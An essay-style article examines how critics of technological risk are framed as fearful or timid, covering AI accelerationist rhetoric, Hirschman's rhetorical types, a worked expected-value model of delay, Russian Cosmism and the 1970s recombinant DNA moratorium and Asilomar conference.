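# Growth Against Fear: How Calling Caution Timid Has Shaped Debates over Technological Risk

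## What is a growth-versus-fear framing?

A growth-versus-fear framing presents a dispute about a technology's risks as a contest between people who want progress and people who are afraid of it. Speakers have used it against critics of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and, most loudly since 2023, artificial intelligence. They describe these critics as timid, panicked or hostile to progress. The charge may accompany an argument about costs and probabilities or replace one, and much of the difficulty in judging these disputes is telling which.

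The word "frame" comes from the study of communication, and the definition that fits best here is from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember, in a way that promotes one reading of it. Entman wrote that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and suggested American support for the other side. A single sentence can do several of these things, though many sentences do none of them.

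In February 2025 the US Vice President, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." That sentence contains most of the elements in Entman's scheme. "Won" presents AI as a race, so the problem is that America might lose, and the cause would be worry. "Hand-wringing" adds a moral judgement, since it describes anxious people who do nothing useful. Vance gave the remedy in his next sentence, which The Washington Times (2025) also quoted, saying the future "will be won by building", from power plants to chip factories. He named no hazard, at least in these lines, so his listeners had no probability, size of harm or price of a safety measure to check. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a speaker includes. He also observed that a frame can become fixed in a single term, which people then find hard to avoid. Accelerationists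 use two such terms, "doomer" and "decel", for people who warn of AI catastrophe or want development slowed.

### Five recurring moves

People who use this framing most often respond to a claim about a hazard by calling the speaker fearful. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against what he called the "hysterical fear and paranoia" around AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. On the website of his investment firm, a16z, he conceded that a moral panic may start from "a legitimate concern", but he argued that panic inflates the concern and makes serious problems harder to confront. He also questioned the motives of AI's critics, dividing them into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms economists borrow from Prohibition to distinguish sincere supporters of a ban from people who profit from it.

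By September 2026 the charge about motives had grown much louder. President Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and his adviser David Sacks had attributed them to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The charge of a hoax is hard to reconcile with the charge of timidity, because people who are frightened of a hazard believe it is real. But either charge lets the accuser avoid discussing the hazard itself.

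Accelerationists also count delay as lives or wealth lost. Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he called the deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end. That is a fair question, and Andreessen's passage is weak because it leaves out the harm AI could do. Still, unlike the talk of hysteria, the argument concerns a real quantity. Delay does cause losses, and anyone who proposes it should estimate them.

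People who use this framing also tend to list past warnings that failed. Andreessen described the fear of losing jobs to machines as a "recurring panic" that goes back hundreds of years, and NonZero Newsletter complained that he places anyone who dissents in a long line of doubters who were always wrong. Trump did the same when he suggested that the people calling for AI guardrails had also warned about climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Climate change fits poorly on such a list, because the warming happened. A record of false alarms is some evidence, but only if the person compiling it also counts the alarms that proved right.

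Another argument against caution is that a rival will go ahead anyway. Trump said of the supposed conspiracy against AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China". People conflate two claims here. The first is that the rival will build the dangerous thing regardless, so restraint at home barely reduces the hazard. The second is that the rival will gain power while the cautious country waits, which is a further disadvantage of waiting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and ABC News quotes him asking the government for help with international coordination. His statement about recklessness doesn't answer either claim on its own, though coordination would answer both if anyone could get it.

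The grandest of the moves is the appeal to nature or destiny. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Two of its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that it aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they meant what they saw as a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture ever more free energy. Even if they are right about the physics, nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. A reader made this point in a comment below the post, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed younger living things. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also undercut their own appeal by objecting that over-regulation slows progress, because if regulators can slow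 a process, people have some choice about its pace.

### Hirschman's scheme and the mirror image

Much of this is old. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three staple claims that opponents of reform have made since the French Revolution. Perversity is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. Futility is the claim that it will change nothing. Jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger some earlier, hard-won gain.

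If safety rules are the reform, several of the accelerationists' arguments fit the scheme of perversity, futility and jeopardy. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI kills people is a perversity claim, and the argument that a rival will build the technology anyway is a futility claim. Vance made a clear jeopardy claim in Paris when he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", a line that R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes with approval. Calling the speaker fearful doesn't fit the scheme, because it criticizes the person who warns rather than the proposed measure.

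Accelerationists make strange reactionaries, though, since they resist regulation in order to bring about a much larger change. So they also use the arguments that Hirschman found among progressives. In an essay for The American Prospect he set these out as counterparts to the first three:

- Disaster is close, so we must act now whatever the side effects.
- History is on our side, so resistance is pointless.
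- The reform will strengthen what we have already achieved, so there is nothing to trade off.

Both sides of the AI dispute appeal to fear. The "will of the universe" is the argument from history restated in the language of physics, and the prospect of defeat by China is a version of the argument from approaching disaster. Hirschman advised reformers to give up both arguments because, he said, each appeals to "anxiety and fear" rather than judgement.

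His advice would also apply to people who warn of AI catastrophe, and here it goes too far. A reviewer in the conservative magazine Chronicles pointed out that disaster sometimes is imminent, and gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended in exile on Taiwan. The New York Review of Books called the reactionary objections "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". Since "often" does not mean always, recognising an argument as a stock type does not settle whether it is false in a particular case.

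Critics of haste use a recklessness framing, in which the people who want speed are greedy or careless and caution is the brave course. It has the same four functions: the problem is haste, the cause is greed or credulity, the judgement is irresponsibility and the remedy is restraint. For example, Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) describes Andreessen's outlook as a "faith" and a "totally unjustified confidence" about the future. The article also criticises Andreessen for not addressing hazards such as racial bias and the mass production of hoaxes. That criticism has substance, but calling him a believer does not show that the harms are large. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried in remarks quoted by ABC News that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He may be wrong,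 but people can debate both the hazard and the time frame he named.

### Separating the frame from the argument

Calling a delay "timid" frames the choice without adding to the argument about whether the delay is worthwhile, as an invented example shows. In this example, a hazard has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss (the chance times the size) is 10 units. A year's delay causes a loss of 2 units but halves the chance of the hazard, which reduces the expected loss by 5 units, so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance were 0.2% instead, the expected loss would be 2 units and the delay would reduce it by only 1, so waiting would be a mistake. Delay breaks even when the chance is 0.4%.

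In general, delay pays when

chance × size of loss × share of the risk that delay removes > cost of delay.

Most of what accelerationists say can be restated as claims about one of these terms, and those claims deserve an answer. If a rival will go ahead anyway, delay might remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. At a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, delay then saves 1 unit, which doesn't justify the 2 units lost by waiting. If people also die during the delay whom the technology would have saved, the loss from waiting might be 6 units, more than the 5 saved by halving the risk. A long run of false alarms is a reason to lower the estimated chance of harm. Those who warn of the hazard can argue in turn that 1,000 units is far too small a figure if the risk is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, because nobody could try again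 afterward.

An expert's character is relevant to a risk estimate only when the estimate relies on the expert's word. Suppose the only evidence for the 1% figure is the word of an expert who has overstated such risks fivefold in the past. The better estimate is then 0.2%, which reverses the answer. But this adjustment requires a track record, and it doesn't weaken any independent evidence for the hazard.

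The wording can still do harm, because an adjective may affect what people choose without changing the expected outcomes. Entman relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other gave a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people, 72%, chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people die, only 22% chose it, though the outcome was identical.

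### Precaution, burden of proof and influence

People in real disputes rarely agree on the probabilities, and much of the quarrel is over what to do without that agreement. The precautionary principle is the best-known answer. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* codified the idea globally for the first time. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a weak form of the principle because it covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures, so a government can apply it and still do the calculation above.

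Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the innovator, who must show that the work is safe before going ahead and so loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can tell whether the chance in the example is 0.2% or 1%, a strong rule makes the work wait, while permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technologies by default and dealing with harms after they appear, lets it go ahead. The weak rule forbids only treating the doubt itself as the reason for doing nothing. The R Street Institute contrasted precaution with permissionless innovation when it praised Vance's speech, and opponents of precaution have written counter-rules, such as Max More's proactionary principle of 2004. An argument against the strong form may well not apply to the text that governments signed in Rio.

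The year's delay in the example would be a moratorium, an agreed or imposed temporary halt. A moratorium can apply to a line of research or to a kind of law, so the same person can campaign for one moratorium and against another.

Whether a framing ever changed a policy is much harder to establish than whether people used it. Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. Three tests help:

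1. The people who made the decision used the framing themselves.
2. The decision followed the framing in time and matched it in content.
3. Money, rivalry between states or new evidence does not explain the decision better.

Vance's Paris speech shows why timing belongs among the tests. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, weeks before Vance spoke, so the speech cannot have caused the revocation, though the same framing may have played a part earlier. The third test is the hardest to pass. According to Basu, Trump is drawn to AI by a race with China, a vast construction programme, technology magnates competing for his attention, and a booming stock market. Any of these could have led a president to the same policy even if he did not think the critics timid.

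## Did the Russian Cosmists treat caution as timidity?

The Russian Cosmists were philosophers, scientists and poets of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who wanted humanity to defeat death and settle the universe. According to *No Man's Space* (Simakova, 2016), accelerationists have taken an interest in them since about 2012, and so have transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Despite this later interest, the Cosmists mostly did not frame growth as opposed to fear. They condemned resignation, the acceptance of death and natural disaster as unalterable, but people can refuse to resign themselves to a danger and still handle it carefully. A small group of anarchists in the early 1920s came closest to showing contempt for caution.

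### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian who owned no furniture and lived mostly on tea and hard rolls, according to Sarah Young's *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected* (2013). He published nothing. According to the historian Asif Siddiqi's *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016), two disciples edited his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task* and gave away the first volume, which had a print run of 480 copies. The common task, which Fedorov meant literally, was to abolish death and bring back everyone who had ever died.

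In *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) trace Nikolai Fedorov's thinking to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which led him to study nature as a force that kills. He thought death was a defect with causes, so people could repair it. He called it "merely the result or manifestation of our infantilism" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*) and described human beings as still minors. He was criticizing the character of the whole species, and the fault he named was passivity.

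The next duty was to ancestors. If immortality were limited to the living, humanity would remain divided between them and the dead, so every generation had to return in the flesh. Russian has separate words for the resurrection that believers await (*voskresenie*) and the active raising of the dead (*voskreshenie*), a difference that Medzibrodszky considers crucial for Fedorov, whose task was the second. Fedorov wrote that "Christ showed us what was to be done, but not how", and he looked to science for the method.

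Scientists would need to control nature, because natural forces kill people and then scatter their remains. Fedorov began one section of his book with the words "Nature—This is our enemy". According to Siddiqi, Fedorov's projects included regulating the weather and controlling the Earth's movement, so that people could steer the planet like a giant spaceship.

Fedorov had two practical reasons for wanting to settle space. The particles of the dead had dispersed through the universe and somebody would have to collect them, and the Earth couldn't hold all the generations at once. He cited Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply, and concluded that this problem would remain unsolved if people refused to leave the planet. He also hoped that a balloon hovering over the ground would foster "courage and ingenuity" in the people below.

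### Fedorov's quarrel with progress

Still, Fedorov did not favour growth. In passages translated by Chepurin and Dubilet, he called progress "generational egoism" because it lets sons judge their fathers and treats past generations as an acceptable sacrifice. "Progress is true hell", he wrote, and he thought the proper human task was to save its victims. In excerpts in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, he hoped for handicrafts in place of mass production and life-giving tools in place of armaments. Jędrysko (2014), in *Dwa symbole. Dwie koncepcje postępu i diagnoza kryzysu współczesności N. F. Fiodorowa*, describes this vision as a rustic, anti-progressive society joined to a technological utopia.

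Fedorov also warned about science. He argued that scholars who pursue knowledge for its own sake end up contributing to war, either because others turn their discoveries into weapons or because merchants turn them into goods, which leads to competition and then to fighting. The argument appears in the reading notes titled Christian Transhumanist Association's *The Russian Cosmists*. The part about trade is crude, since plenty of competition ends without a war. But Fedorov was still describing a hazard, and anyone who equates such warnings with fear of progress would have to conclude that he feared progress too.

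Fedorov's remedy was to direct all research towards the common task. Everyone would have to take part, and Siddiqi remarks that one can read this as distinctly totalitarian. Fedorov's scheme is close to the opposite of permissionless innovation.

### Tsiolkovsky, the Biocosmists and Bogdanov

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher, worked out the mathematics of reaching space with liquid-fuelled rockets and published it in 1903. He also published 68 far stranger works of philosophy. He believed that everything consists of tiny living atoms that recombine for ever, so that death is an illusion. Siddiqi lists his reasons for leaving the Earth as overpopulation, various geological and cosmic threats, and the eventual extinction of the Sun. This is a precautionary argument, because Tsiolkovsky took distant hazards seriously and wanted people to act before those hazards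 arrived.

Tsiolkovsky believed that humanity would perfect itself once in space. In a piece he finished in 1918, he wrote that the good of every atom required the extinction of the "lowest races".

The Biocosmist-Immortalists, a group that the poet Alexander Svyatogor co-founded in 1920, demanded rights, whereas Fedorov had set out duties. Their 1922 manifesto, as quoted in ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018), proclaimed a "right to exist" (which covered immortality, resurrection and rejuvenation) and a "freedom to move in cosmic space". When Lenin died in 1924, they announced a programme to resurrect him.

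Svyatogor mentions timidity in the group's 1922 creed, published in English as *Our Affirmations* (2015), where he writes that "fear for one's life gives rise to timidity, baseness, falsity, and distortion". But he was explaining what death, which he proposed to abolish, does to everybody, and wasn't answering anyone who had warned of a danger. In *The Doctrine of the Fathers and Anarchism-Biocosmism*, Svyatogor (1922) also called the thinking of rival anarchists "cowardly and weak-willed", but that dispute was about their clinging to the teachings of Bakunin and Kropotkin, the movement's founding theorists, and didn't involve technology.

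Svyatogor came closest to scorning caution at the end of the creed. He admitted that the Biocosmists might make serious mistakes and probably faced death, but wrote that the prospect of such failures "does not trouble us", because people with great goals and firm resolve always win in the end. A man who is certain of victory has no reason to ask how much harm a mistake would do, or who else it might harm. Such people do sometimes lose, as Svyatogor did when Soviet authorities arrested him in 1937 and sent him to the camps, where he died, according to Simakova.

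Alexander Bogdanov, a physician and early Bolshevik, hoped to rejuvenate people by blood transfusion, an idea he could test in practice. He died in 1928 after a blood-exchange experiment on himself. He could also imagine immortality going badly. In his short story *Immortality Day* (1912), a chemist who has lived for a thousand years finds life on Earth intolerably repetitive. Bogdanov at least risked his own body, whereas perfecting humanity as Tsiolkovsky wanted would have harmed the people Tsiolkovsky wanted to be rid of.

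### Destiny and the cost of delay

The appeal to destiny is the easiest of the five moves in the growth-versus-fear framing to find among the Cosmists. Tsiolkovsky titled a 1928 brochure *The Will of the Universe*. The founders of effective accelerationism used the same phrase in 2022, though that doesn't establish that they borrowed it. Svyatogor wrote that the Revolution would "undoubtedly" embrace Biocosmism, but in the same paragraph he urged revolutionaries not to hesitate, which would have been unnecessary if the outcome were certain.

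The Cosmists only half developed the idea that delay kills people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fedorov blamed the learned for defending an order that struck people down with "famine, plague, and death", and accused them of treating crop failures and disease as matters for a narrow discipline. This amounts to saying that inaction kills, but his belief in resurrection weakens the case against delay. If the living will eventually raise everyone, people who die during a delay lose some years of life but get the rest back, whereas a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would leave nobody to raise the dead. Fedorov believed that if people did not unite in the task, God would save only the elect. On those premises, it would make sense to accept a very long delay to avoid even a small risk of extinction. Tsiolkovsky had even less reason to worry about deaths during a delay,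 because he thought that nobody really died.

Fedorov and Svyatogor did not list false alarms or argue that restraint was pointless because a rival would go ahead anyway. They had little occasion to, because none of their opponents was asking for a delay on grounds of safety. Those opponents were priests, scholars and old-fashioned anarchists who thought death inevitable.

### A movement named afterwards

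Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky called himself a Cosmist. According to Siddiqi, the term "Russian cosmism" probably first appeared in print in a 1970 encyclopedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. In the late 1970s a few Soviet philosophers led by Svetlana Semenova began using the term for Fedorov's ideas, and the literature grew rapidly in the 1990s. Simakova calls Cosmism "a set of quite disparate ideas" and says the effort to unite its adherents began in the late 1980s.

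Not all the supposed Cosmists saw themselves as allies. Svyatogor wrote that the Biocosmists had about as much in common with Fedorov "as with any priest". He also reasonably objected that the common task, by reassembling the atoms people had when they died, would give them back bodies that could die again. His claim to have developed Biocosmism without knowing of Fedorov is less convincing. A revolutionary in 1922 had good reason to disown an Orthodox defender of the tsar, and the biography printed with the English translation says that Fedorov's writings had influenced Svyatogor since about 1913.

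The link between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky is weaker than many accounts suggest. Sarah Young calls Tsiolkovsky a disciple, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Fedorov his "teacher-mentor". Siddiqi checked the manuscript of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography and found that the published version says he "met" Fedorov in a Moscow library as a teenager, while his pencil notes say only that he "noticed" him. Tsiolkovsky mentioned Fedorov nowhere else in his writings, and he credited Jules Verne with planting the idea of using rockets to explore space.

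Scholars still disagree about how to read the group. George Young (2012), in *The Russian Cosmists*, treats religious and scientific Cosmists together in one history, though he concedes that some people would call them "kooky". In the anthology *Cosmismo ruso*, the philosopher Boris Groys (2022) introduces Cosmism as a "biopolitics of immortality", meaning power over people's biological lives. Chepurin and Dubilet reject that reading because Fedorov refused to put the living first and judged every social arrangement from the standpoint of the dead. Their case is strong for Fedorov but would be much harder to make for Svyatogor, who ranked the immortality of the living above resurrection.

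### Did Cosmism shape the Soviet space programme?

Popular writers have given Cosmism much of the credit for Soviet spaceflight. The film-maker George Carey, whom Siddiqi quotes, wrote that Fedorov set Russians on course for Yuri Gagarin's "moment of glory". Siddiqi found no evidence for this and could not connect any of the leading campaigners for space travel in the 1920s with Fedorov's ideas. Sergei Korolev, the architect of Sputnik, read the popular science of Yakov Perelman, and Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that put Gagarin into orbit, said that one of Perelman's books had sent him in the right direction.

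The people who made the decisions about the Soviet space programme did not use Cosmist ideas. Rivalry with the United States and the official cult of science explain the programme better. Siddiqi considers whether these men hid their real motives from the censors, and points to the hundreds of memoirs about the programme that came out in the 1990s. Many of the authors were highly critical of the Soviet state and had little reason left to protect its official materialism, yet none of them hinted at a mystical inspiration.

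A weaker claim can still be defended, that many educated Russians of the period wanted to master nature and some of them held office. Vernadsky headed a government commission whose goals included harnessing solar energy, although he had probably never heard of Fedorov. The novelist Maxim Gorky had, and he passed one of Fedorov's aphorisms to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state: freedom without command over nature is like freeing the peasants without giving them land. Siddiqi calls this sort of resemblance a "cultural echo", which seems about right.

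### Cosmism against transhumanism

Russian politicians and ideologues have made more use of Cosmism since the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council, proposed it as the basis of "Russia's national identity", according to The Conversation. The Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012 and partly funded by the presidential administration, has since taken up the idea. Its members want to define an ideology for the Russian state.

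In November 2020 the club devoted an issue of its journal to the difference between Cosmism and transhumanism. The contributors described transhumanism as a Western project to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines, and Cosmism as a quest to spiritualise humanity that takes the biblical promise of resurrection literally. Club members also apply the word "transhumanism" loosely to feminism, globalisation and sustainable development. But they distance themselves from conservatives and environmentalists who distrust technology as such, and call their own position "technocratic traditionalism". They criticise the West as godless and individualistic, so they too have little need for the charge of timidity. Unlike Fedorov's writings, theirs describe a contest with a rival civilisation.

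The club draws on Fedorov selectively. He did think that Russia's backwardness suited it to begin the great transformation, as Sarah Young notes, so the nationalist reading has some basis. But he also wanted history to stop being a struggle of "East against West" and hoped life-giving tools would replace armaments. The club, by contrast, has had a missile-carrying Russian strategic bomber, the *Izborsk*, named after it since 2014.

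## Whose warnings shaped the rules on recombinant DNA?

Unlike the Russian Cosmists, molecular biologists in the 1970s faced calls to delay research for safety reasons, first from their own colleagues. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some feared they would create new germs. Their warnings about germs escaping from laboratories shaped the American rules. People who worried about weapons, the redesign of human beings or the working conditions of technicians received much less attention, except for a while in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After politicians also became alarmed, several of the scientists who had first raised the alarm began to call it hysteria.

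### The experiment in Berg's laboratory

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into the human gut bacterium *E. coli* so that the bacteria would copy them. In June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack objected that Berg would be using "a bug that grows in your gut". If the bacteria escaped, they might carry cancer genes from person to person. Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in people, though several million had already received it by accident in early polio vaccine.

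Berg saw no danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment a few months later. Mertz's worries went further than Pollack's. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces them to a course she took at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where her teacher, Ethan Signer, had discussed the eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Mertz gave up work on recombinant DNA altogether, and later said that it was "for society to decide" whether a discovery benefited it.

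Berg preferred to discuss health hazards. That same summer, at a school in Sicily, students kept him up until midnight arguing about human engineering, and he "couldn't get a word in edgewise", according to an account quoted by Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

In January 1973 he brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale University complained that precautions would slow cancer research. Even if five or ten people lost their lives, he said, this "might be a small price" for the lives that the research would save. Black was arguing with unusual candour that delay kills, but he had no evidence for how many people the research would kill or save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that he couldn't accept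 the deaths so easily, because the people who died might have no connection with the work and no share in the fame. Four years later Watson was taking a very different position.

Berg then had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. Everyone had them, so the virus had infected, or at least reached, them all. Nobody had fallen ill, but Pollack had been right that what people handled at the bench could get into their bodies.

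### The letter of July 1974

The technique soon became much easier. Mertz and a colleague found in 1972 that an enzyme called *Eco*RI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA cut in the same way. The next year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and got the combined plasmid to multiply in *E. coli*. Both original plasmids carried genes for antibiotic resistance. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. Researchers began telephoning Berg for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he found that some of them were planning "some kind of horror experiment" and had given no thought to its dangers.

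After scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into recombinant DNA, Berg met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. One of them, the geneticist Norton Zinder, said that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Zinder was presenting caution as brave, and at that point it did take some nerve, because the group was asking its competitors and itself to stop work in the most exciting field in biology.

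Eleven scientists, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, signed the resulting letter, which three journals published that July. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

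They also urged researchers to think hard before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such work, to set up a committee and write guidelines. Finally, they called for an international meeting. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that it was "universally observed" and describes it as the first in the history of science.

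### Who was at Asilomar

The meeting took place at Asilomar in the last week of February 1975. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists who had agreed to file no stories until it ended. Berg drew up the final guest list. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view", which was a gap in a meeting about what organisms would do outside the laboratory.

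Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the movement against the Vietnam War, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. It asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decisions. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and Sydney Brenner, a British organiser, said that most people read it and threw it away. The organisers also considered inviting Signer, Mertz's old teacher, who proposed to talk about eugenics and who controls research, but decided against it. Still, the group wasn't simply shut out. One member, Jonathan King, told an interviewer that sending "one left guy" to a conference of 150 people would have been a set-up.

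David Baltimore of MIT opened the conference by taking two subjects off the agenda. He excluded the genetic engineering of human beings because its ethics and politics might obscure the technical discussion of hazards. He also excluded weapons, even though he said that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". There was a case for these limits, since the scientists had three and a half days, their expertise was in bacteria, and they had no authority over armies. But one of the conference's own working groups had concluded that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard, and it wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning it.

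On the last morning at Asilomar, Baltimore explained why the organisers had left biological weapons out of their statement. He said opinion was split, and some people saw it as a matter of the right to free inquiry. Berg offered a vaguer sentence, that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and the conference accepted it. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. Those who raised the subject therefore had reason for concern, although a sentence from Asilomar would hardly have stopped the programme, and a treaty against biological weapons came into force a month later anyway.

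The scientists argued fiercely about the remaining hazards. The working group on plasmids produced a long and strict classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson called for the moratorium to end without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wanted stricter limits than his panel did. In a one-man minority report, he asked that nobody join animal virus DNA to other DNA until safer carriers existed. His panel moved closer to his position a day later.

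Fear of legal liability and government control helped break the deadlock. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up controlling the research. Berg said that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote a statement overnight, proposing that work resume with containment matched to the estimated risk. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The new NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules the next day.

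### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, to keep organisms in the room, and a level of biological containment, so that any that escaped would die.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
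| P3 | A laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air leaks in rather than out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known germs |
| EK1 | The ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
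| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

A researcher could combine weaker physical containment with stronger biological containment, or the reverse. Cloning random fragments of monkey DNA, which might contain hidden tumour viruses, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Neither kind of containment was enough alone. If someone spilled a litre of dense EK2 culture, which holds roughly a trillion bacteria, about 10,000 would be expected to survive.

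Scientists had to follow the guidelines because the NIH could withdraw their grants, but companies that took no federal money could ignore them. At a public hearing on the draft, some speakers objected to this gap, while others asked for more public representation. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had been among the most cautious people at Asilomar, warned that scientists writing rules for their own experiments would seem to have a vested interest. According to Yi, the NIH then published the guidelines much as the experts had recommended.

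### Cambridge and its citizens' board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He asked in the press whether the work would be "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a packed hearing that lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later, it voted for a three-month moratorium.

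The Cambridge dispute was more than a case of public panic. Vellucci also asked, sensibly, whether it would be safer to do this work in an isolated place than in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Earlier rules had treated the hazard as a matter between a laboratory and its funder. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Cambridge turned it into a matter of public health, over which American cities have wide powers. Science for the People helped by pointing out that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

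The council appointed a review board of residents, among them a nun, an engineer, physicians and a community activist. They visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. Their standard was that the work be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". This sounds like the strong form of the precautionary principle, and applied literally it would have required them to ban the research. In January 1977 they recommended allowing it, with restrictions beyond those of the NIH and health checks for the people who did it. The board also narrowed the agenda, much as Baltimore had done, by setting aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its task.

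The resulting ordinance was stricter than the NIH guidelines, though Distillations describes it as a local version of them. The city prohibited P4 work and set up its own committee to oversee the universities. Baltimore complained to MIT that the city was forbidding research the NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now."

Laboratory workers' warnings had less influence than residents' did. In the spring of 1976, members of Science for the People at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. Respondents raised problems such as a lack of clean places to eat, poor training and no occupational health service. These concerns had little to do with fears of Frankenstein and were largely absent from the national debate. In a recorded interview on Web of Stories, Watson later mocked the regulations, saying their net effect was to stop people drinking Coke in the laboratory.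 That rule had some justification, given what had been found in the blood of Berg's staff.

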